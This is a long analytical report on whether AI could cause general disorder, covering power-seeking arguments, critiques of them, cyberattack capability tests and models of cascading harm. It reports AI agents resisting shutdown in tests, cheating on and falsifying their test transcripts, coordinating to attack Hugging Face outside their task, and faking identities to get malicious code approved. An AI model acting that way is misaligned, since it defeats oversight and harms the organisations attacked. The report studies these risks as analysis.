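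Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically. For example, suppose a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3/4 chance that the top-ranked outcome is one of those three. If a running system could reach 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%. Under most possible goals, the system therefore does better by staying on and keeping its options open. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the result to some systems that don't choose perfectly.

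The argument's weak point is the phrase "at random", because developers train systems towards particular goals, and a system whose goal is to finish one job has no reason to resist shutdown afterwards. The argument also needs a reason to expect misalignment, and Hadshar describes two. In *specification gaming*, a system does what its designers literally specified instead of what they wanted. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and the system learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. Researchers trained one system in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner, and when the cheese was somewhere else, the system went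 to the corner instead.

Even a power-seeking system might keep essential services working, because it would run on electricity, chips and network connections. Instrumental convergence would therefore give it a reason to protect power stations, at least while it needed people to operate them. It might still cut off services to stop people from intervening, or as a side effect of something else. But a successful seizure of power would probably lead to disempowerment rather than general disorder, because the system could get more resources from a working economy than from a ruined one.

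### Katja Grace's objections

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would bring existential catastrophe. Grace grants that some of these gaps can probably be filled. She works at AI Impacts, which also published Hadshar's review.

Grace's main doubt is about how single-minded AI systems will be. Instrumental convergence is most dangerous in a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal. Grace thinks a useful system might instead resemble an employee who makes sensible plans to keep Walmart profitable but wouldn't manipulate everybody's brains to do it. Buyers may well prefer such a system, as employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules. In the discussion of *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a reader replied that competition would have the opposite effect, because beating rivals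 is so valuable that somebody would set AI systems to improving themselves. Nobody has measured whether buyers' preferences or competition would have the stronger effect, and Grace's complaint is partly that the argument for catastrophe includes no attempt to do so.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares some of her doubt despite his warnings about AI. He has called the idea that AI systems will focus on a single narrow goal a "hidden assumption". A participant in the discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology* objects that the idea is the conclusion of a careful argument, not an assumption.

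Grace also questions whether slightly wrong goals would be disastrous. People's values also differ from one another, and a system that learns values from many examples may get close enough. Programs that generate pictures of faces, for example, almost never leave out the nose. She concedes that this doesn't reassure if a system only pretends to have the goals its trainers wanted. Goals may also be short-term. A player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time accumulating resources to play better chess later.

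Intelligence also doesn't automatically bring power. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it. Grace attributes most human power to shared knowledge and cooperation. AI systems might not have the money or legal rights to take part in that cooperation, although she guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

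*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that slight changes to the argument for AI existential risk avoid them. Even if her objections hold, they are less reassuring about essential services than about extinction, because an AI system could severely damage a power company or a bank without a long-term plan, a single overriding goal or more power than humanity.

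### From a boat race to real break-ins

In 2023 most of the evidence came from toy examples like the boat race. Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, including a few harmful cases outside the laboratory. One healthcare algorithm used predicted costs to estimate how ill patients were, and it underestimated how sick Black patients were because less money was spent on their care. She found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralisation and no convincing real-world case of an AI system seeking power. She judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", based partly on interviews with six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of whom were sceptics.

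Two years later, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown directly by giving models simple tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they report that some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Ambiguous instructions therefore probably explain much of the effect, although some models still interfered when Palisade told them not to.

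In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. About 700 then joined the attack. They mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

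The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group of agents, which a simple theory of self-preservation would not predict. Tens of thousands of agents, at most about 6% of the total, used the message board, though many of the rest may never have found it. At least one agent that found out about the attack refused to take part because the attack was malicious.

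IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the intruders ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customer data or the availability of the service. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many agents' runs ended the next day, for reasons the investigators don't know. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, and an organisation that takes a week to notice what its own agents have done can't rely on its staff to switch them off in time.

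The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators state that the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's access terms as extremely restrictive and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. METR itself wants deeper inquiries into causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

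Cotra, speaking for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". Others mostly blame bad engineering. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do" in a badly secured test, and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls the attack negligence. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. If training rewarded that behaviour, this is misalignment in the ordinary sense.

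Other developers had similar incidents. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that Anthropic's Claude breached three organisations during security tests and that Meta revealed a similar incident. A malicious software package from one of the Anthropic models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Duprey's (2026) *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet'* reports that OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about agent incidents by late September. Notifying an organisation doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gained access to its systems.

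While testing new models for the government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In one case an agent created fake identities to persuade a software developer to approve malicious code. AISI knew of no real-world harm. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's explanation, reported in IT Brief UK, is that the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale.

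AISI then tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were software supply-chain attacks, which tamper with code that other people's programs rely on. Astra isn't necessarily more inclined to attack than Sol, because a more skilled model would complete more attacks even if it attempted them equally often.

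Astra did better than Sol in a different simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600 tasks, which would produce more than 600 serious flags a day at a million tasks a day. The number of incidents can therefore grow with use even as a model becomes better behaved on average.

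Cheating is also common on longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) finds cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. It also covers 44 misalignment incidents, about 25 of which involved deceptive behaviour.

The 2026 incidents make one part of Hadshar's review out of date. She used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking, which covers active efforts "to gain and maintain power" in ways the designers didn't intend. Agents have now gained unauthorised access to real computers because doing so helped them with a task. The evidence that they try to maintain power is much weaker, since the main goal at Hugging Face was to pass a test that would soon end. Grace's point about short-term goals still counts against a lasting takeover, but a short-term goal was evidently enough to motivate an attack.

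### What AI adds to an attacker's skill

AISI measures hacking skill in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared models given the same amount of computing power. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A few months later, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks in a separate set of narrower tests, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

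Industrial control systems matter more for essential services because they operate physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. In AISI's seven-step industrial simulation, no model released up to February completed more than three steps. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reportedly completed an industrial simulation in about three of ten attempts, though Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* treats the figure as unconfirmed. These simulations have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that it could do so against a competent security team.

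Criminals and governments already use these abilities. Sabin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that researchers at Google and Anthropic found hackers automating attacks with groups of agents. When Claude's safeguards hindered them, some switched to open-source models, which no company can monitor or cut off. The security firm Calif used AI to help build a demonstration worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could take over WeChat accounts without the victims clicking on anything. Such cases are good evidence that AI makes attacks easier, but the crimes Sabin describes are mostly extortion and surveillance. Extortionists need their victims to recover and pay, so terrorists or a state at war are more likely to have a motive to cause a lasting outage.

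AI companies report attempts to misuse their systems in biology but say little about how far those attempts got. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* raises the possibility, still a conjecture, that future AI systems could design pathogens and chemical agents that no human has contemplated.

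The best experiment on novices is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of constructing a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Nearly everyone failed to complete the core series of tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain this (p = 0.059). In a later analysis of the pooled results, the estimated uplift on a typical task was a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from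 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

This is evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent virologists by 2025. It is weak evidence about 2026 models, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable trial, and weaker still about superintelligence. The trial also left out trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they already have the practical skills the novices lacked.

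A disease would disable essential services, such as power stations and payment networks, by leaving too few of their engineers well enough and willing to come to work. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had 37 control-room staff live on site so that they wouldn't catch COVID-19. Measures like this can keep a small essential workforce going through a pandemic of that severity. An engineered disease that killed a large share of the people it infected would make this much harder, particularly for hospitals, which can't isolate their staff from the sick.

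### Amodei's warning about the internet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most specific warning about uncontrolled agents, though it is a claim about what could happen rather than a forecast. Amodei worries that a swarm more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and about as misaligned, "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could happen within 6–12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. The damage might be hundreds of billions of dollars, and he expects it to grow after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

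Amodei had made a broader claim in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes powerful AI as more skilled than the most capable people at anything they can do through a computer, including giving orders to humans and controlling laboratory equipment. He compares millions of copies of such a system to a country of geniuses, which would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Fortune, he expected there to be enough computing power for millions of copies by about 2027. The September warning covers roughly the same period but is easier to check, because it specifies an outcome and a window of a few months.

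Some security professionals support parts of it. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells security software, said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gulf News that an agent might rent or steal computing power elsewhere, so that its developer could no longer switch it off. These are reasons to expect serious damage, but none of these scenarios requires control of the whole internet.

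Critics think a complete takeover is close to impossible. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, a mobile security firm, points out that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so a flaw in one doesn't open the others. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues that a swarm of AI agents would be expensive to run because it needs powerful chips, whereas an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines almost for free. The companies that provide commercial models can cut off agents that run on them, and anyone using open-source models has to pay for computing power or steal it. Lee says these limits give defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over botnets.

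Sabin also notes that the Hugging Face agents ran with their safety filters off, which is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a public chatbot. But AI companies run their most capable models internally before anyone else has them, sometimes without those filters, so the behaviour is harder to rule out there.

Amodei doesn't explain what "taking over" would mean for anyone who uses the internet. Hijacked computers usually keep working, because whoever controls a botnet can't use computers that don't work. His damage figure is also small relative to world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Even $500 billion would be under 0.5% of that. By the definitions used here, a loss of that size would be disruption unless it fell on essential services.

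In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator all had technical disruptions, and the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin was nevertheless 98% certain that the disruptions were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK attributes the regulator's disruption to a router installation, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. The outages therefore don't support Amodei's warning, which covers a period that hasn't begun.

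### From a breached company to a lasting outage

Attackers who get into a company's office computers still have to reach the systems that deliver its service, stop them, and keep them stopped while engineers try to restart them. To cause a national outage, they would have to do this at many operators at roughly the same time. The agents at Hugging Face gained access to dozens of servers without interrupting the service.

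The harm from an attack on a power grid depends partly on how quickly operators can restore service. In the best-known attack, in December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The attackers had prepared for months but could not keep the power off. A longer outage would probably require physical damage to equipment such as large transformers, whose replacements can take two years or more to arrive.

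Hospitals recover much more slowly. Criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's national health service in May 2021, and full recovery took more than four months, according to a review by the consultants PwC. The criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, and recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without it. Doctors went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating emergencies. The disruption lasted long enough to meet one part of the definition of general disorder, but it affected only one sector, which kept working, though badly.

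A payment system can fail for weeks too. In February 2024 an attack shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of US medical claims. In an American Hospital Association survey, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Change's owner, UnitedHealth, lent providers billions of dollars while it rebuilt the system. The loans worked because UnitedHealth had the money and the banks were unaffected, so an attack that also stopped the banks would have prevented them.

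The widest outage of recent years began by accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The outage supports Madduluri's point that one supplier can affect the whole world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, and about 97% of the affected systems were back online within a week, although many needed a technician to restart them in person. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, a small fraction of Amodei's figure.

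AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. But a repair protects only the operators who install it. The WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in 2017, two months after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw it exploited. Hospitals and utilities often run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, so cheaper discovery of flaws may favour attackers until those operators install the repairs.

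No attacker effectively obstructed the repairs in these cases. The hackers in the Ukrainian case couldn't stop people from closing breakers, the criminals in the Irish case handed over the decryption key, and the faulty update couldn't adapt to the repairs. Many capable AI agents working together might monitor engineers' messages and disable each system again as it was restored. This would be the most important difference between AI attacks and earlier ones, but there is no real-world example of it yet. The oldest defence is to disconnect the equipment and run it by hand, as the Ukrainians did. This works even against a very intelligent attacker if it can act only through a network, but it requires manual controls and enough people who know how to use them. Utilities that automate their control rooms tend to lose both.

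## Whether separate harms would combine into general disorder

The attacks on Ireland's hospitals, US medical payments and Ukraine's grid each did most of their damage within one sector, while the rest of society carried on and could help. General disorder would require one shock that hit many sectors, several shocks at once, or trouble that spread from one sector to others. Three recent academic accounts describe how AI could cause general disorder without any single decisive event. They predict very different amounts of disorder, though other writers tend to group them together.

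### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by one superintelligent system with what she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a major effect. In her account, a disturbance starts in one place, spreads along the connections between economic, political and military systems, and grows as each system reacts to the others. Past a certain threshold, the systems as a whole change abruptly.

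She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the top 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked messages are so convincing that people can't trust the news or even their private correspondence. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, people riot, and years of distrust make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

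This is plainly general disorder, followed by possible collapse. But the scenario doesn't illustrate very well the hypothesis that a modest disturbance will bring society down once it is fragile enough, because a successful attack on the grids of three continents would be among the worst disasters in history even for a healthy society. Showing that the earlier harms mattered would require comparing the same attack with and without them.

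Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is poor evidence that societies then collapse, since most governments and essential services kept working. Connections also make it easier to get help to places that need it, as when electricity companies send repair crews to each other after storms. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to refine and validate her hypothesis. Until someone builds convincing ones, the hypothesis remains a description of what could happen.

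### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail why separate harms might make each other worse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. He sets aside the most extreme possibilities at the start by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that people can still follow the pace of change, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. His model therefore mainly covers widespread, very capable AI rather than an all-powerful superintelligence.

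One could look for interactions pair by pair. For instance, hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Bales looks instead for harms that reduce society's general ability to respond, because these would make almost any other harm worse. He describes four:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. As inequality rises, more people compete for elite positions, and those who fail may try to overthrow the elite with the support of others who have lost out. Bales takes this argument from Peter Turchin and from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
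- Repeated attacks and accidents can exhaust money, staff and patience. At the peaks of the pandemic, for example, the UK's health system had little capacity left for anything else.
- Rich people may not notice the damage, or have much reason to repair it, if they have private hospitals and gated communities.
- Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

These mechanisms are plausible, and the first three don't depend on any new AI ability. But Bales focuses on how things could go wrong, and he acknowledges that harms can also offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to regulation that prevents other accidents. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study. This supports the view that separate harms could combine into general disorder, but not that they probably would.

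In this model, disorder is mostly a stage on the way to one of three final outcomes: power may become extremely concentrated, people may hand over most important decisions to AI, or AI systems may seize control. Bales suggests that AI might first weaken a state, which could let authoritarians take over in a coup and then use AI to make the state very strong. Such a country would go through a period of disorder, followed by a despotic order that might last much longer.

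### Losing influence in good order

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers, so businesses have to attract both customers and workers. A state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Harmful ideologies tended to die out if they ruined the communities that believed in them.

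If AI does the work, these reasons to look after people become weaker. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and a government that relies on taxes on AI profits has less need for a healthy, educated population. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. For example, firms that grow rich by replacing workers can spend more on lobbying against limits on AI.

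Using one system to repair another can also backfire. If the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people become more dependent on the state at a time when it needs their work and taxes less. Compensating people for unemployment in this way could therefore prevent unrest this decade but leave them with less power in the next.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly predict an orderly loss of human influence. They think a state run largely by AI might have less crime, more tax revenue and better public services, and that AI-assisted police might predict and stop protests before they start. If they are right about policing, general disorder is less likely.

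They also describe a harsher version in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. Society would then no longer meet its population's basic needs, which would count as collapse on a needs-based definition even if nobody rioted and the data centres stayed fully powered.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines these ideas under the heading "gradual loss of control". It defines the risk much as Kasirzadeh does, as an accumulation of lesser disruptions until a critical event. Its flowchart, however, follows *Gradual Disempowerment*, with AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. A survey or forecast that used this category would be hard to interpret, because a high probability could mean that people expected years of riots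 or hardly any. The paper is more helpful on prevention. Because no single system causes the harm, much of the work has to come after release, in how society uses AI and supports people.

### How feedback multiplies a shock

Bales notes that feedback loops are most worrying when their effect fades slowly, or not at all, with each cycle. A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, can show how much this matters.

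Suppose a shock causes s units of disruption, and each unit causes k further units elsewhere. The first round adds k × s, the next adds k² × s, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is:

total disruption = s + ks + k²s + … = s / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5, total disruption is twice the original shock. At 0.9 it is ten times the shock, and at 0.95 it is twenty times. At k = 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit, though in practice it would stop growing once nothing was left to disrupt.

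Countermeasures can be useful without stopping the shock. If backup generators, manual controls and emergency payments cut k from 0.9 to 0.6, the total falls from 10 to 2.5 times the shock. The same reduction of 0.3 has much less effect in a society that is already resilient. For example, cutting k from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the total only from 2 to 1.25 times the shock.

The model so far treats k as fixed, but Kasirzadeh and Bales both think that damage makes society more vulnerable to further damage. Suppose instead that k is 0.5 until total disruption passes 30 units and 1.1 after that, because repair crews, budgets and trust have run out. A shock of 10 units grows to 20 and stops, and so does a second shock of 10 a few years later, after society has recovered. If both arrive together, disruption starts at 20, grows to 30 and then 35, and keeps growing because k is now 1.1.

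Timing therefore matters as much as size, which is one reason to worry about very fast change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related point about new weapons, AI-assisted autocracy and other challenges that might all arrive within a few years. But the model doesn't show that any real society has such a threshold or where it would be. Nobody has measured k for a whole society, and it probably varies widely between sectors and countries. An estimate would also have to be very accurate to be useful when k is close to 1, since a k of 0.9 multiplies the shock by ten and a k of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred.

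### Resistance and correction

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a detailed critique of the gradual accounts, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in August 2026. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse, which in the model means that they describe everything that raises k and leave out what lowers it. People in their scenarios watch society slide towards disaster without organising, striking, voting for someone else or changing the rules.

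Jedlička finds this implausible, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organised resistance, from English machine-breakers onwards. Activists opposed to AI have already gone on hunger strike, and some people have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting the data they learn from. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of US data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project.

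He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protection for workers and may absorb job losses with less conflict, while China's government has more power to control both AI and what people say about it. If so, disorder that began in one country might not have the same effect in others.

The charge that the gradual accounts leave out correction is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and in a footnote she discusses the point at which correcting feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect AI surveillance and policing to make it ineffective. They also discuss ways to strengthen human control. Jedlička is right that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about who would resist or how, which makes it hard to judge whether correction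 would come in time.

Resistance can either calm a society or divide it. A strike that wins new rules reduces disruption. But Jedlička also imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He thinks the transition to a society ruled by technology is unlikely to happen without attempts at significant revolt. If he is right, orderly disempowerment is less likely and disorder more likely.

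### Disorder caused by expectation

Jedlička proposes that the expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people act as if superintelligence were already arriving or inevitable. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest alone wouldn't qualify. It might even prevent superintelligence, which would make the prediction of its arrival self-defeating.

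His analogy is a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Silicon Valley Bank had made real losses on its bonds, but it failed in March 2023 because customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day and tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning. Regulators shut the bank that day, and over the weekend the US government guaranteed all its deposits. The guarantee slowed the panic, but another large bank, First Republic, failed within two months.

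A bank run depends on each customer having an incentive to withdraw early, whatever the others do, because those who wait may get nothing. Petrol shortages can work the same way. In September 2021, British drivers who heard that a few filling stations had closed rushed to fill their tanks, and within days about two thirds of the country's independent stations had run out.

Many reactions to AI don't have this structure. Someone who waits a month before joining a protest loses little, and a law against superintelligence is still worth supporting after others have backed it. The analogy fits investors better, since those who sell first get the best price. A milder version applies to education. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes AI more necessary. That effect is slow, though,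 and leads to dependence rather than disorder.

Public reactions in 2026 offer a first test of the proposal. In February, shares in several companies named in Citrini Research's unemployment scenario, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply as the essay spread among investors. Investors were reacting to an imagined future, and the financial system easily absorbed the fall. In April, police arrested a man after someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack didn't set off wider violence.

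The political response has mostly gone through ordinary channels. Sanders and Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence, and Amodei argued publicly for slower development. If such efforts succeeded, they might meet Jedlička's definition of a social singularity without any rioting, so a social singularity is not the same as general disorder.

In November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a rumour linking computer failures to superintelligence. This rumour came closer to the bank-run pattern because one of the failures was at JPMorgan Chase. If people were more frightened than they are now, a claim like this from a senior official during a real problem at a bank could plausibly start a run.

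People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. Jedlička points out that what the public believes caused layoffs may matter more politically than the actual cause. Even if remote work explains much of the fall in hiring of young workers, many of them may still be angry at AI companies.

So far, the expectation of superintelligence has produced market falls, isolated violence and much political activity, but nothing close to general disorder. This is only weak evidence about the future. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people hide their discontent until they see others express it, so revolutions surprise even those who take part. He may be right, but his argument makes Jedlička's proposal hard to refute, because the proposal is then compatible with both calm and unrest.

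If disorder did come this way, people's beliefs about superintelligence would have caused it, rather than superintelligence itself. Those beliefs could have the same effect even if the technology turned out to be impossible.

### Rival states that act early

Governments have more reason than most people to act early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country's pursuit of superintelligence could tempt its rivals to attack before they lose the chance. A state that controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and a state that built one and lost control of it would also put the others in danger. A rival that expected either outcome would have a reason to sabotage the project, by methods ranging from secretly spoiling a model's training to bombing a data centre.

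They give two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964, and their rivals came to tolerate their having nuclear weapons. The cases show that leaders and intellectuals can be tempted by preventive attack but can also decide the risk is too great.

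Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither attack led to a lasting breakdown of order, but Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a superpower's data centres would be much more dangerous, so we can't infer much from these cases about what the United States or China would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep rivalry between states from ending in disorder, as the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept the peace, because no state would bid for dominance if its rivals could easily wreck the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, allow some visibility into their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

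Rivalry would lead to general disorder if sabotage grew into a war between major powers, or if the damaged data centres also ran hospitals, banks and power grids. The danger from damaged data centres increases as more services move to the same buildings. The danger of war increases when governments have little time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy's view that a decision forced within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis would have been far riskier. A government that believed a rival was days away from superintelligence might think it had no more than 24 hours to decide.

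This is probably the most credible way for expectation alone to cause very great harm, because only a few leaders need to be frightened, rather than millions of citizens. It also resembles a bank run more than public protest does, because a state that waits may lose its only chance to act.

### A blackout followed through

The blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how quickly a failure can spread. That afternoon, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, so its operators didn't know their grid was in trouble. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. Their load moved to other lines, which then overloaded. Just after 4 p.m. the failure spread beyond Ohio, and within about eight minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

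For those few minutes, each failure caused more than one other, so k was above 1 within the grid. The cascade stopped because equipment automatically disconnected the failing area from its neighbours. A joint US–Canadian investigation found that operators could probably have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. That was roughly 2.4% of the demand the grid eventually lost. A small countermeasure can therefore have a very large effect if somebody notices the problem early enough to use it.

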